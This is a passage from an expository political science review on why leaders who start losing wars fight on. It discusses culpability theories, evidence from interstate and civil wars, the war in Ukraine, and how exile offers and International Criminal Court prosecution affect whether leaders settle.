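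Stevenson also explains persistence in a way that applies to every government. British leaders repeatedly chose between the next offensive, which might succeed, and a negotiation that might give up gains within reach. They never made a single decision to fight for four years and lose three-quarters of a million lives for victory. Each new sacrifice was easier to accept because stopping would have made the earlier deaths seem pointless. Ransom's *Gambling on War* (2018) uses prospect theory to make a related argument, also independent of regime type, that a mixture of confidence, fear and willingness to gamble led European leaders into risky strategies.

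Some historians place more weight on ideology. In the 1960s, Fritz Fischer set off a long controversy by arguing that German leaders had pursued a program of conquest. Leaders who sincerely wanted an empire would have rejected a modest peace even if they had not feared revolution. This may well describe Ludendorff, who welcomed the chance to expand in the east. It fits Bethmann less well, because he was prepared to accept much less than he would say in public.

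### Weisiger and Reiter on distrust of the enemy

Goemans looks for the obstacle to peace inside the losing country, while Weisiger argues that the longest and deadliest wars usually come from commitment problems between the two sides, especially the kind Powell described, in which a declining country attacks a rising one. The declining country has large aims from the start because only a major victory will stop its rival's rise, and early defeats do not make settling seem any safer.

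In some cases, the country under attack knows that it had no plan to harm the attacker, so it wrongly concludes that the attacker simply likes war and will break any agreement. It then refuses to negotiate and demands unconditional surrender. Weisiger finds only four wars since 1816 that fit this pattern: the Paraguayan War of the 1860s, the European and Pacific wars of the Second World War, and the Iran-Iraq War.

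Some dictators fight to the end when Goemans's theory predicts a settlement, partly because their enemies refuse to settle. From 1943, the Allies publicly demanded Germany's unconditional surrender, so Hitler could not have settled for a moderate loss even if he had wanted to. Saddam Hussein behaved more as the theory predicts. In 1982, he withdrew most of his forces from Iran and sought a ceasefire, but Iran's leaders regarded his regime as corrupt and fought on for six more years.

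Weisiger accepts that leaders sometimes fight wars their people would not choose, but he thinks such wars stay limited. To keep fighting, the leader has to persuade people that the war is in their interest. Deaths and defeats make that harder, especially when the fighting is intense. Eventually subordinates ignore the leader's orders, or someone more willing to negotiate takes over. Such a war can be long or intense but not both, so this kind of leadership cannot explain the First World War, which was both.

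Germany partly contradicts this argument. Its leaders used censorship to hide bad news, and the army fought intensely for more than a year after the Reichstag voted for a negotiated peace. But many Germans still supported the war, so leaders did not simply impose it on an unwilling population. The war ended much as Weisiger would predict. In October 1918, when Germany was already seeking an armistice, the navy's commanders planned a last battle against the British fleet. Sailors refused to take part, and their mutiny grew into a revolution.

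Reiter (2010), in *How Wars End*, also emphasizes distrust. A country that does not trust its enemy to keep a peace agreement may seek total victory, so that it can prevent a breach by annexing the enemy, occupying it or replacing its government. One puzzle Reiter sets out to explain is why Germany attacked again in the west in 1918 after making peace with Russia.

This attack helps separate explanations that otherwise make similar predictions. If German leaders had been fighting mainly to stop Russia's rise, Brest-Litovsk solved their problem and should have made them more willing to settle. If they mainly needed gains to satisfy the public, Brest-Litovsk gave them those too, and they could have offered a generous peace in the west in return for keeping the east. A defender of Goemans could answer that the Allies were unlikely to let Germany keep its eastern conquests, so the regime could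 not count on a peace with any reward. Distrust of Britain and France would also explain the attack, as would the belief that Germany now had a chance to win before the Americans arrived in force.

| Explanation | Prediction for Germany | Evidence from the war |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of punishment after any loss (Goemans) | Leaders refuse moderate terms and need larger gains as deaths mount | Bethmann feared a peace without reward, but his private aims shrank |
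| Private information | Aims fall after bad news and rise after good news | Fits the private aims and the expansions of 1917 and 1918, but not the refusal to lower aims in public |
| Fear of a rival's rise (Weisiger) | Aims are large from the start, and Russia's collapse makes settlement easier | Fits the early aims, but not the offensive of 1918 |
| Distrust of any agreement (Reiter) | Leaders demand control of places that would protect Germany in another war | Fits the high command's demands in Belgium, but less so the civilians' willingness to restore it |

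The high command's reasoning supports the explanation based on distrust. Hindenburg and Ludendorff opposed giving up territory in order to divide the Allies because they thought another war was inevitable and did not want to enter it in a weaker position. That belief would explain their demand for Liège and the Flanders coast, regardless of what they expected to happen to them at home.

Goemans's theory better explains Bethmann's conduct. Bethmann thought the high command's aims were unrealistic and would have accepted much less, but he feared that a peace without gains would destroy the monarchy. That fear kept him from preparing the public for compromise as chancellor. The fear does not explain why German aims expanded after Russia collapsed. The commanders demanded that expansion because they thought they were winning.

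## Leaders who started the war and leaders who inherit it

Regime type also cannot easily explain why a government rejects a settlement one year and accepts one the next, because a country's institutions seldom change in the middle of a war. Its leaders change more often. Russia made peace in 1918 under the Bolsheviks, who had opposed the war from the start and could blame the tsar for it. The political scientist Sarah Croco has built a theory on the difference between leaders who start a war and leaders who inherit it.

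### Blame and the freedom to settle

Croco (2011), in *The Decider's Dilemma*, calls a leader culpable if they were in office when the war began, or took office during the war and have a political connection with a culpable predecessor. A minister who takes over from a culpable prime minister of the same party is therefore culpable too, but an opposition leader who takes over is not. Croco (2015), in *Peace at What Price?*, defines culpable leaders as those whom people can credibly link to the decision to enter the war. The two definitions can give different results for the leader of a country that comes under attack, who was in office at the start but may have had no choice about fighting.

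In one theory, people at home punish a leader for a bad result only if they can blame that leader for the war. A leader they can blame therefore holds out for a better result, while a blameless successor can settle.

Prorok explains why it can make sense for supporters to punish a leader who started a losing war but spare one who inherited it. Supporters judge a leader's competence from how the war has gone and whether the leader is responsible for it. Suppose half of potential leaders are competent, and that wars go badly 20 percent of the time when competent leaders choose them and 60 percent of the time when incompetent leaders do. If a war goes badly, supporters should put the chance that the leader who started it is competent at only 25 percent, so an average replacement would be an improvement. A successor who took over when the war was already going badly did not choose it, so supporters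 should still give him an even chance of being competent.

If the leader who started a war settles on poor terms, his failure becomes final, but while the fighting continues he can still hope for a result that vindicates him. In the earlier example of three leaders in the same losing war, he is in the position of Leader A, who fights on, and his successor is in the position of Leader C, who settles and probably stays in power. But here the two leaders can govern the same country under the same constitution, a month apart.

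Prorok adds that a founder who compromises goes back on promises he made when the war began. In one of her examples, senior members of Palipehutu-FNL, a rebel group in Burundi, removed its founder, Kossan Kabura, in February 2001 after rumors that he was negotiating secretly with the government. Several years later, his successor settled on similar terms, and nobody punished him. The case illustrates the penalty for founders who compromise, although the group's view of peace may have changed in those years. It fits the theory's main prediction less well, since the founder was apparently the one who wanted to talk.

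### Evidence from wars between states

Croco built a dataset to test the theory. According to her slides, *Understanding Leader Behavior*, it covers 85 wars, 291 warring states and 396 leaders, which implies that roughly a hundred leaders came to power while their country was already fighting. Her analysis accounted for the enemy's war aims, the balance of forces and whether the country had entered the war voluntarily. Culpable leaders were more likely than others to achieve favorable outcomes. When leaders lost, domestic audiences were willing to punish the culpable ones but spared the rest.

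The result on punishment supports the theory directly, but the result on outcomes could have another explanation. If countries tend to change leaders when a war is going badly, successors will often take over a war their country is already losing, and they will do worse on average whether or not they feel freer to settle. Controlling for the balance of forces removes only part of this difference, because measures of a country's strength may not reflect the recent collapse of its army.

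Quiroz Flores and colleagues studied how long culpable leaders fight, using 84 wars between 1849 and 2003, which they divided into 271 country-wars, one for each participant in each war. After two years, about 25 percent of country-wars under culpable leaders were still going on, compared with about 15 percent of those under non-culpable leaders. But culpability had no clear effect once they controlled for the country's institutions, population and military capabilities, the number of participants and how long the war had already lasted.

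Quiroz Flores and colleagues say they expected this, because a culpable leader can shift the blame to a minister. But a foreign minister lost office in only about 5 percent of the monthly records in their data, and culpable leaders who kept their minister should still have been reluctant to accept defeat. A difference in definitions may matter more. Quiroz Flores and colleagues count only the leader who initiated the war as culpable, so they treat a successor from the same party as not culpable, while Croco would count that successor as culpable.

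Political scientists have also disagreed about whether losing a war is more dangerous for democratic leaders or for autocrats. Croco and Weeks (2016), in *War Outcomes and Leader Tenure*, argue that the answer depends on whether people see the leader as culpable and whether the country's institutions make the leader vulnerable to removal. Non-democracies vary greatly in how vulnerable their leaders are. According to Croco's slides, the two analyzed statistically the risk of losing office for all leaders at war since 1945, letting the effect of culpability differ between regimes and controlling for the leader's age, economic growth, civil war and whether the leader founded the regime. They find that the outcome of a war matters most for the tenure of leaders who are both culpable and vulnerable.

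Leopoldo Galtieri and Saddam Hussein were both dictators who started wars and lost them, but they differed in how easily other officers could remove them. Galtieri headed a military junta in Argentina, and his fellow officers forced him out within days of Argentina's surrender in the Falkland Islands in June 1982. Saddam was just as culpable for the invasion of Kuwait, but no group of officers in Iraq could dismiss him.

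Croco and Weeks study how long leaders stay in office but not what happens to them afterward, which leaves a gap in the argument about democracies. A prime minister who started a losing war may be able to settle and retire safely. Culpability by itself therefore gives leaders a stronger reason to gamble in countries where former leaders go to prison than in countries where they retire safely.

### Evidence from civil wars

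Prorok tested directly whether culpable leaders prolong wars. She randomly sampled 102 pairs of opponents, each a government and a rebel group, from 60 civil wars under way at some point between 1980 and 2010. About half the pairs were in Africa. No comprehensive list of rebel leaders existed, so she compiled one, giving actual power more weight than formal title, as Archigos does. The dataset has 286 state leaders and 193 rebel leaders. In 58 percent of cases, the government or rebel group kept the same leader throughout, but a few governments had twelve.

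She also devised a new measure of how wars end, because the usual categories don't show which side gained. When Mauritania made peace in 1979 with Polisario, the movement fighting for Western Sahara, it gave up its claim to the territory and agreed to withdraw its troops. Existing datasets would record this as a negotiated settlement for both sides, although Mauritania had conceded every major issue. Prorok scored each side from 3 for total victory to −3 for total loss, according to how much of its original aims it achieved.

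About 10 percent of the conflicts in her data ended in any given year. A conflict was less likely to end when a culpable leader was in power. Culpable leaders in office at the end had made fewer concessions on their central aims and were more likely to have reached an extreme outcome, either a major victory or a total defeat. They were also more likely than other leaders to be punished after doing badly in the war.

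The finding about extreme outcomes is the most distinctive sign of gambling, because a leader who turns down compromises should end up with either total victory or total defeat. Greater skill or determination cannot explain the pattern unless most of the extreme outcomes were victories, since a better commander should suffer fewer total defeats.

The result on duration is also stronger than it first appears. Every war begins under a culpable leader, so a war that ends quickly will nearly always end under one. This should make culpable leaders seem quicker to end wars, but Prorok found the opposite.

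Leaders in civil wars have more to fear from the enemy than leaders in most wars between states, because both sides usually have to live in the same country afterward. A rebel who makes peace comes within reach of the government's police and courts. The government may also want to get rid of a rebel founder it does not trust to keep an agreement, which gives him another reason to go on fighting.

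Prorok studies this problem in Angola, where the rebel movement UNITA reached peace agreements with the government in 1991 and 1994. Its founder, Jonas Savimbi, refused to take up his government position and stayed away from the capital, Luanda, because he feared prison or assassination. Both agreements failed, and the war resumed. Government troops killed Savimbi in February 2002, and his successor, Paulo Lukamba Gato, soon accepted a settlement that Savimbi had rejected.

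Gato had been one of UNITA's hard-liners, so Prorok argues that his freedom from blame explains his change of course better than his beliefs do. This is a good reply to the suggestion that founders fight on only because they are true believers. But UNITA was losing the war to advancing government troops and had just lost its founder, so it might have settled under any leader. Gato may not have been free of blame either, since he had belonged to UNITA's Political Bureau under Savimbi, which looks like the kind of political connection that makes a successor culpable under Croco's definition.

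*Domestic institutions, leader tenure and the duration of civil war* offers a different explanation for why some governments take so long to make peace. It finds that leaders who have been in office longer fight longer civil wars, and argues that this is because the rebels think they know what to expect from such leaders. The rebels took up arms because of the leader's record, so they do not believe his offers to change. This commitment problem is worse where no institution can hold the leader to a new policy.

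A leader who started the war has usually been in office longer than one who inherited it, so Prorok's comparison may partly reflect rebels' distrust of long-serving leaders. A guarantee of personal safety could help a leader who fears punishment, but it would not persuade rebels that he will keep his word.

A successor who is free of blame may still be in danger. *Leader culpability and coups during civil war* (Sudduth 2020) argues that a leader's culpability affects who is likely to attempt a coup. When a war is going badly under a culpable leader, his close allies hesitate to remove him because they share responsibility for the war and would inherit the rest of the blame. Middle- and low-ranking officers have more reason to act because they do the fighting. A leader who is not culpable and wants to negotiate faces a greater threat from his inner circle, whose members may disagree about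 the terms. A successor may therefore have more trouble getting his colleagues to agree to a settlement than the leader who started the war did, even if he is more likely to survive one.

### Replacing the leader, the coalition or the minister

If blame for the war keeps a leader from making peace, replacing that leader should help. Quiroz Flores and colleagues discuss Croco's account alongside one by Elizabeth Stanley and John Sawyer, who look at the whole governing coalition rather than only the leader. Stanley and Sawyer argue that wars end when the coalition in power changes. This can happen without a new leader, for example when a prime minister brings an opposition party into the cabinet.

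The Korean War, the subject of a book by Stanley, shows both why this idea is appealing and why it is hard to test. Harry Truman was president when the United States entered the war in 1950. Dwight Eisenhower, a member of the other party, took office in January 1953 and accepted an armistice that July. He could present the war as his opponents' failure, as the theory suggests. But Stalin had died that March, and the new Soviet leaders wanted the war to end. By then, the front had hardly moved for two years.

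Leaders may also lose office because the war is already ending. Voters who are tired of a war may elect a candidate who promises to stop it, in which case their weariness explains both the new leader and the peace. Barack Obama had opposed the invasion of Iraq and withdrew American troops at the end of 2011, but George W. Bush had agreed to that deadline with Iraq's government in 2008. A researcher comparing leaders who started wars with their successors would credit Obama with a withdrawal that Bush had already accepted.

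Researchers have tried several ways around this problem. Prorok used matching, which compares cases that are alike in the respects she could measure, and her results held. Matching cannot account for things that nobody measured, such as a private decision to seek peace. Quiroz Flores (2012) modeled changes of leader and the end of wars together, and found that a change of leader is more likely to end a war in an autocracy than in a democracy. This might be because a fallen autocrat's supporters often lose power with him, while a new elected leader may still need many of the same voters.

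Leaders who die of natural causes provide a cleaner test, because a heart attack does not depend on whether peace is near. But such deaths are rare. They caused only eight of the 73 wartime changes of leader in one of the samples that Quiroz Flores and colleagues used.

The same researchers' finding about foreign ministers suggests that a leader can escape blame without leaving office. They chose the foreign minister as the likely scapegoat because a leader can fault the country's top diplomat for failing to get better terms. The finding depends heavily on their statistical model. In a simple model, wars were no more likely to end in defeat in months when the foreign minister lost office than in other months. The effect appears only in models that allow for hidden causes of both the minister's dismissal and the war's end. For example, leaders determined to fight on might also be quick to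 dismiss ministers, which would hide any tendency for dismissals to bring peace.

With this correction, the estimated effect of dismissing the minister is to raise the chance of a war ending in defeat in a given month from an average of about 1.4 percent to about 70 percent. A cabinet reshuffle is very unlikely to have so large an effect, which is a reason to distrust the correction. The researchers also ran the model on only the periods when the leader who had started the war was still in office, which is the situation their theory describes. In those periods, the data gave no clear sign of the hidden causes that the correction assumes.

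The estimated effect is also large when the model includes every way a war can end, even victory, though a leader who is winning does not need a scapegoat. Governments may tend to change ministers around the end of a war, whatever its result. The idea that leaders can shift blame is plausible, but this evidence for it is weak.

Replacing a leader does not help end a war if that leader did not control the decision to end it. Germany replaced its chancellor in July 1917 and again that autumn, but the high command stayed in place, and the war continued for another year.

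### Russia's war in Ukraine

Vladimir Putin ordered the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the war was still going on in June 2026. That month, Gutterman and Raufoglu (2026), in *Putin's 'War Trap' And The Potential Price Of Peace*, reported that analysts thought peace could pose major risks in Russia, not least for Putin himself. Their article is a news analysis from Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, a broadcaster funded by the United States government. As commentary on what might happen, it cannot establish what Putin fears.

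Croco's theory gives the claim some support. Putin is clearly culpable, since he announced the invasion on television. In September 2022, he declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia, although his army did not control all of their territory. This made it easier for Russians to compare any later settlement with what he had promised. Prorok would expect a leader in this position to find concessions especially risky.

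The claim that peace on any terms would be dangerous for Putin goes further than the theory does. Croco and Prorok expect a leader responsible for a war to fear a bad settlement, but a favorable one should clear him of blame. If even a favorable peace is dangerous for Putin, the danger must come from something other than blame for a defeat. It may come from large numbers of armed and discontented men returning home, which Goemans suggested gave some rulers a reason to keep their soldiers at the front.

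The opposing view is that Putin controls the story well enough to sell almost any settlement. He described the aims of the invasion as the "demilitarization and denazification" of Ukraine, which are vague enough for him to declare them achieved. The state controls Russian television, and a law from March 2022 allows courts to imprison people for spreading what the authorities consider false information about the army. Putin also stayed in power after Russian troops withdrew from around Kyiv in the spring of 2022 and from the city of Kherson that November, about six weeks after he had declared it Russian. In Croco and Weeks's terms, he may be culpable for the war but not vulnerable to losing power over how it ends.

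In June 2023, Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenary group, sent his men toward Moscow after months of complaining about how the defense ministry was running the war in Ukraine. The mutiny, which ended within a day, was the most serious armed challenge to Putin's rule since the invasion. It suggests that Putin cannot count on continued fighting to keep him safe, but it does not show that he would be safer after a settlement. A leader can also survive a retreat more easily than a final peace, because after a retreat he can still promise victory.

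Other explanations for the war's length do not depend on Putin's survival. He may believe Russia can outlast Ukraine and its Western supporters. After the retreats of 2022, Russia still held a little under a fifth of Ukraine, so he has not had to see himself as losing, and a leader who expects to win is not gambling for resurrection. He may also want Ukraine for its own sake. Seven months before the invasion, he published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians are one people. Or he may expect an independent Ukraine to use a ceasefire to rearm and move closer to NATO.

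Ukraine's government has its own reasons to refuse a settlement, above all the fear that Russia would attack again. President Volodymyr Zelensky was in office when the full-scale invasion began, so he is culpable under Croco's 2011 definition, although Ukrainians have little reason to blame him for Putin's decision to invade. He too would have to answer at home for giving up territory. Even if Putin wanted to stop, the two governments might not agree on terms.

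In principle, outsiders could tell these explanations apart by seeing whether Putin lowers his demands after setbacks and whether an offer of personal safety would sway him, but they can observe little of this while he is in power.

A successor's decisions about the war would provide better evidence, but their meaning would depend on the successor's connection to the decision to invade. Someone from Putin's inner circle would share the blame for the invasion under Croco's definition, and might be no freer to end the war than he is. A leader with no connection to the decision could call it Putin's war and make peace. If a successor from the inner circle quickly accepted terms that Putin had refused, shared blame would not have been the obstacle that Croco's theory supposes.

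## Threats to a leader's life and offers of safe exit

A leader who is to blame for a war may have many people at home to fear, and none of them can promise that the others will leave him alone. A foreign enemy that threatens him personally has more control over the danger, because it can carry out the threat or offer to drop it.

A leader who fears rivals at home has a reason to keep fighting. An enemy's threat to kill or capture him unless the war stops gives him a reason to settle, but only if he believes that yielding will make him safe.

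When the enemy demands that a leader give up power, complying also exposes him to his rivals, because he loses the police and soldiers who protect him from them. He then needs a safe exit, which is an offer of exile, amnesty or immunity in return for giving up power or stopping the fighting. Exile takes him out of his rivals' reach. An amnesty is a government's promise not to prosecute, and it does not bind foreign courts. Immunity bars a court from trying him. Foreign courts normally cannot try a sitting head of state, but he loses some of that protection when he leaves office, which gives him another reason to stay.

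### Why a threat needs a promise

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1960s that a threat has to leave its target a choice. A guard who shouts that he will shoot if an intruder takes one more step also implies that he won't shoot if the intruder stops. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that power makes it hard to convey both the threat and the promise convincingly. A very powerful state can easily carry out its threats, but the same power lets it punish a target that has already complied, so its promises are believable only if it has a record of restraint.

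In a survey experiment, a nationally representative sample of Americans read about an imaginary dispute with China. The descriptions varied in how powerful China was and whether it had shown restraint in the past. Respondents were more willing to accept China's demands when they believed both its threat and its promise. Greater power made the threat more believable and the promise less so, while a history of restraint made the promise more believable. The respondents were judging a national policy and faced no danger themselves, so the experiment is better evidence for the general logic than for how a frightened president would act.

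Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls the same problem the assurance dilemma. He cites counts that put the success rate of American threats at only 18, 29 or 31 percent, and he thinks weak promises are a large part of the reason. The rates may also be low because governments ready to give in do so before anyone threatens them, which leaves mostly stubborn ones in the data. Pauly's main evidence is therefore four detailed histories of pressure on South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran over their nuclear programs.

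One of the obstacles he describes is that a target often faces several parties that can punish it independently, so satisfying one may not be enough. This is especially serious for a leader considering exile. The United States might promise to leave a former dictator alone, but a prosecutor in The Hague, a judge in Madrid and the new government at home would not be bound by that promise.

### How far a leader must believe the promise

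Exile can be better for a leader than fighting on even if the host might break its promise. In the earlier example of three leaders in the same losing war, fighting on gave Leader A a 25 percent chance of keeping power, so it was worth 0.25 on a scale from 0 for punishment to 1 for power. Suppose another country offers A an exile worth 0.6, and A believes the host will keep its promise with probability *q*. If the host breaks it, A gets 0. The offer is therefore worth 0.6*q*, which is more than 0.25 if *q* is above about 0.42.

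A should therefore accept a promise that has slightly less than an even chance of being kept, because the alternative is so poor. If the chance of a military recovery were 50 percent, *q* would have to exceed 0.83, and at 60 percent or more even a perfect guarantee would not persuade A to leave. So leaders who still have a fair chance of surviving will refuse exile, and by the time they would accept it, an enemy close to victory may have no reason to offer it.

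Making the threat more severe can also make a leader less willing to leave. Suppose A puts *q* at 0.45, so that exile is worth 0.27 and A is just willing to go. The enemy tries to hurry A by launching missiles at A's bunkers. Even if the army recovers, A now has a 40 percent chance of dying in such a strike, which lowers the value of fighting on to 0.15. But the strikes also convince A that the enemy will pursue A anywhere, and *q* falls to 0.2. This lowers the value of exile to 0.12, so A stays.

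### Demands that a leader step down

Some leaders give up power under threat. Raoul Cédras, Haiti's military ruler, agreed to leave in September 1994 when American paratroopers were on their way to invade. Former president Jimmy Carter negotiated the terms, and Cédras moved to Panama, where he remained free. *Step Aside or Face the Consequences*, a chapter by the political scientist Alexander Downes, examines why some threats demanding that a leader step down succeed and others fail.

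Downes's book *Catastrophic Success* (2021) uses cases from the past two centuries to examine what happens after outsiders remove a government. According to a summary by the Institute for Security and Conflict Studies, which Downes directs, foreign-imposed regime change makes civil war more likely in the target country, makes its later leaders more likely to lose office violently, and does not reduce the chance of conflict between the intervening and target states. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, describes one of his categories as covering cases in which the outsiders remove only the leader.

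Unstable countries may attract more interventions, which would explain some of the violence. But Downes's result suggests why a successor might also hesitate to cooperate with a foreign power. The new leader has to satisfy both a foreign government and people at home, who want different things. If he fails, he is likely to be removed by force, which usually leads to exile, prison or death.

Foreign threats may even help the leader they are meant to frighten. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2003) argued that such threats let a dictator pose as the defender of the nation and portray opponents as agents of a foreign aggressor. Leader A would then be more likely to survive by fighting on, and so would need to trust an offer of exile more before accepting it.

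### Prosecution and the decline of exile

For much of the twentieth century, a fallen dictator could expect to find refuge abroad, whatever he had done. Idi Amin presided over the killing of about 300,000 people in Uganda and retired to a villa in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines went to Hawaii, and Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti went to the French Riviera.

Krcmaric, in *The Justice Dilemma* (2020), argues that this changed in 1998. That year, governments signed the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, and British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the first former leader detained by a foreign state for international crimes. Since then, leaders who have presided over mass atrocities have had to worry that exile will end in prison. Krcmaric calls such leaders culpable, meaning responsible for atrocities, whereas Croco and Prorok use the word to mean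 responsible for a war.

In *The Price of Justice* (2014), an early draft of his research, he tested the idea by recording whether each leader went into exile in each year from 1960 to 2010. He counted a leader as responsible for atrocities from the year the government began a campaign that deliberately killed at least 1,000 noncombatants from one group. The analysis accounted for the intensity of any civil conflict, attempts to overthrow the government, whether the country was a democracy and how closely it voted with the West at the United Nations.

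Before 1998, leaders responsible for mass killing went into exile about as often as others. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Krcmaric 2018) reports that since then they have been about six times less likely to do so. Exile has become rarer among dictators overall, but *Where Do Ousted Dictators Go?* (Escriba-Folch and Krcmaric 2017) notes that leaders without atrocities on their record still go into exile at the old rate. This is good evidence that something changed specifically for leaders responsible for mass killing, since a general shortage of willing hosts should have affected all leaders.

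The size of the change is much less certain. Few leaders after 1998 fit the description, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 2014 draft's estimate runs from a one-third reduction in the odds of exile to a reduction of about 98 percent. The kind of leader who commits atrocities may also have changed. If fear of prosecution now deters cautious rulers, those who still commit atrocities will be unusually ruthless or desperate, and might have refused exile in any period.

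Krcmaric also finds that since 1998 civil wars have been half as likely to end when a leader responsible for atrocities is in power. He finds no such difference before then. If a war has a 10 percent chance of ending each year, it lasts ten years on average, and halving that chance to 5 percent doubles the average to twenty years.

The same fear should also discourage leaders from committing atrocities, because restraint preserves their chance of a safe retirement. Krcmaric reports that leaders before 1998 were over six times more likely to begin mass killings than leaders since then. This evidence is weaker than his comparison of exile rates because it compares all leaders in one period with all leaders in another. The Cold War had ended a few years before 1998, and the superpowers had withdrawn much of their support for brutal governments and rebel movements, so mass killing might have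 declined without any arrests.

Taken at face value, his figures support prosecution. If only a sixth as many leaders commit mass killings and their wars last twice as long, the total years of war under such leaders fall by two-thirds. If prosecution only halves the number of such leaders, the longer wars cancel the gain. A fuller comparison would also include deaths per year of war and the interests of victims, who may value a trial whether or not it deters anyone.

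*I'll Be Back?* (Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch 2022) uses a new dataset of exiled leaders to argue that leaders in exile can destabilize the countries they left. This gives a new government a reason to pursue its predecessor abroad, and an exiled ruler who interferes at home makes it harder for his host to keep its promise to protect him.

### The International Criminal Court and civil wars

The International Criminal Court can investigate and charge leaders during a war. Prorok (2017), in *The (In)compatibility of Peace and Justice?*, tested whether this delays peace, using every pairing of a government and a rebel group in civil conflicts across 48 countries from 2002 to 2013. She found that when leaders face little risk of punishment at home, the Court's active involvement makes a conflict less likely to end, and that this effect shrinks as the domestic risk rises.

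How much the Court discourages a leader from settling depends on the danger the leader already faces at home. Leader B valued settling and retiring safely at 0.6 and fighting on at 0.25. If the Court now has a 70 percent chance of arresting B after a settlement, and B regards a trial as no better than any other punishment, settling is worth only 0.18 and B fights on. A leader who already expects to be executed after a settlement has much less to lose from the Court.

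Such a leader may even see the International Criminal Court as a refuge. *International Criminal Court Intervention in Civil Wars* (Prorok, Just Security, 2025) points out that the Court has no death penalty and guarantees a proper trial. Bosco Ntaganda, a leader of the M23 rebels in the Democratic Republic of Congo, went to the American embassy in Rwanda in 2013 and asked to be sent to The Hague, apparently because rivals within M23 threatened his life. Ali Kushayb, a militia leader in Darfur, surrendered in 2020 after his protector, President Omar al-Bashir of Sudan, fell from power.

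In her account, the Court more often makes bargaining harder. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, did not attend the signing of a peace agreement in April 2008 because he feared arrest. President Yoweri Museveni had offered the group's leaders an amnesty in 2006, but a spokesperson for the Court said that Uganda was obliged to help arrest them. Even a government that sincerely offers an amnesty cannot guarantee that the Court will not prosecute. JURIST's *Accountability Is Deferred Rather Than Delivered* (2026), an interview with the conflict-resolution scholar Johannes Langer, describes the same difficulty in recent mediation, where the people accused of war crimes may be the ones whose agreement is essential.

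The Court tends to become involved in especially brutal conflicts, which may be hard to end for other reasons. Prorok reports that her result holds after she tries to correct for this. But her estimate rests on a small number of conflicts. The Court had opened formal investigations in only eight countries by the end of 2013, though she also counts preliminary examinations.

Prorok and Krcmaric disagree about which leaders the threat of prosecution affects. Krcmaric argues that exile matters most to leaders who expect severe punishment at home, so closing that exit should prolong their wars in particular. Prorok expects the threat to affect these leaders least. Which prediction holds depends on whether anyone offers a comfortable refuge. If no one does, Leader A will fight on whether or not the Court is involved. Given an offer, A would leave if *q* were 0.9, but not if a possible prosecution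 cut it to 0.3. Some of the difference may also come from the data, since Krcmaric studies heads of state and a worldwide change after 1998, while Prorok includes rebel leaders and studies the involvement of one court.

Research on deterrence is somewhat more favorable to the Court. Prorok cites studies in which violence against civilians fell after the Court began examining or investigating a conflict, although the Court has influenced rebels more than governments and does not seem to have reduced sexual violence. In one of those studies, on Libya in 2011, attacks on civilians dropped after the Court's public actions. The Court may therefore have protected Libyan civilians while giving Muammar Gaddafi a reason not to leave. Either effect is hard to isolate because NATO was bombing his forces in the same months.

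### Five offers and what became of them

Individual cases show who was in a position to keep a promise of safety.

| Leader | Who offered a way out | Leader's response | What happened to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Taylor, Liberia, 2003 | Nigeria, with Western help in arranging the deal | Accepted | Nigeria gave him up in 2006, and a court sentenced him to 50 years in prison |
| Saddam Hussein, Iraq, 2003 | The United Arab Emirates proposed exile, and the United States demanded it | Refused | American troops captured him in December 2003, and Iraq executed him in 2006 |
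| Muammar Gaddafi, Libya, 2011 | Several states | Refused | Rebels captured and killed him that October |
| Bashar al-Assad, Syria, 2024 | Russia | Fled as his government collapsed | Russia has sheltered him, reportedly in isolation |
| Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela, 2025 | Russia and, by some accounts, the United States and Turkey | Reportedly refused | American forces captured him on January 3, 2026, and took him to New York for trial |

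Taylor is one of the few leaders responsible for atrocities who have gone into exile since 1998. President Olusegun Obasanjo of Nigeria said publicly that he would not hand Taylor to an international court. Western governments, including some that had helped arrange the exile, then pressed Nigeria to hand him over, and George W. Bush refused to meet Obasanjo until it did. Krcmaric concludes that a host gains so little from sheltering a former ruler that even mild pressure can change its decision.

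Liberia's warring parties signed a peace agreement a week after Taylor left, and his arrest did not restart the war, so the broken promise did Liberia little harm. Any harm was to later negotiations, because other leaders could see that an African president's public guarantee had lasted less than three years.

Saddam Hussein faced a choice between exile and war after years of conflict with Washington. Cebul and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that the Bush administration weakened its threats by refusing to promise that Saddam could stay in power if he gave up forbidden weapons. In March 2003, the United Arab Emirates proposed that Iraq's leaders go into exile with guarantees against prosecution, but the Arab League did not adopt the plan. Later that month, Bush gave Saddam and his sons 48 hours to leave. Saddam may have refused because he distrusted any guarantee.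 But some evidence suggests that he expected other powers to restrain the United States. If so, he overestimated his chance of surviving the war.

In 2003, Gaddafi agreed to dismantle his nuclear program after repeated assurances that the United States would not seek to overthrow him. In 2011, the United States joined a military intervention against him, which Cebul and colleagues say arguably broke those assurances. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for his arrest that June. In the 2014 draft, Krcmaric argues that no host country could credibly promise to withstand the pressure to surrender him.

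The order of events gives some reason to doubt that the Court kept Gaddafi in Libya. He declared on television on February 22, 2011, that he would die there as a martyr, and the United Nations Security Council referred the conflict to the Court four days later. His declaration may have been bravado, and he could have changed his mind later if exile had seemed safe. *Before you go Supporting Exile for Gaddafi, Beware of What You Assume* (2011), a post on the blog Justice in Conflict, observed that those who wanted him in exile and those who wanted him on trial agreed that he should go and differed only over where. That difference may have determined whether Gaddafi was willing to leave.

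Krcmaric contrasts him with Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia, who fled in January 2011 and had not used overwhelming force against protesters. The contrast fits Krcmaric's theory, but Ben Ali had also lost the support of key figures in his regime, so he may have had no way to fight on.

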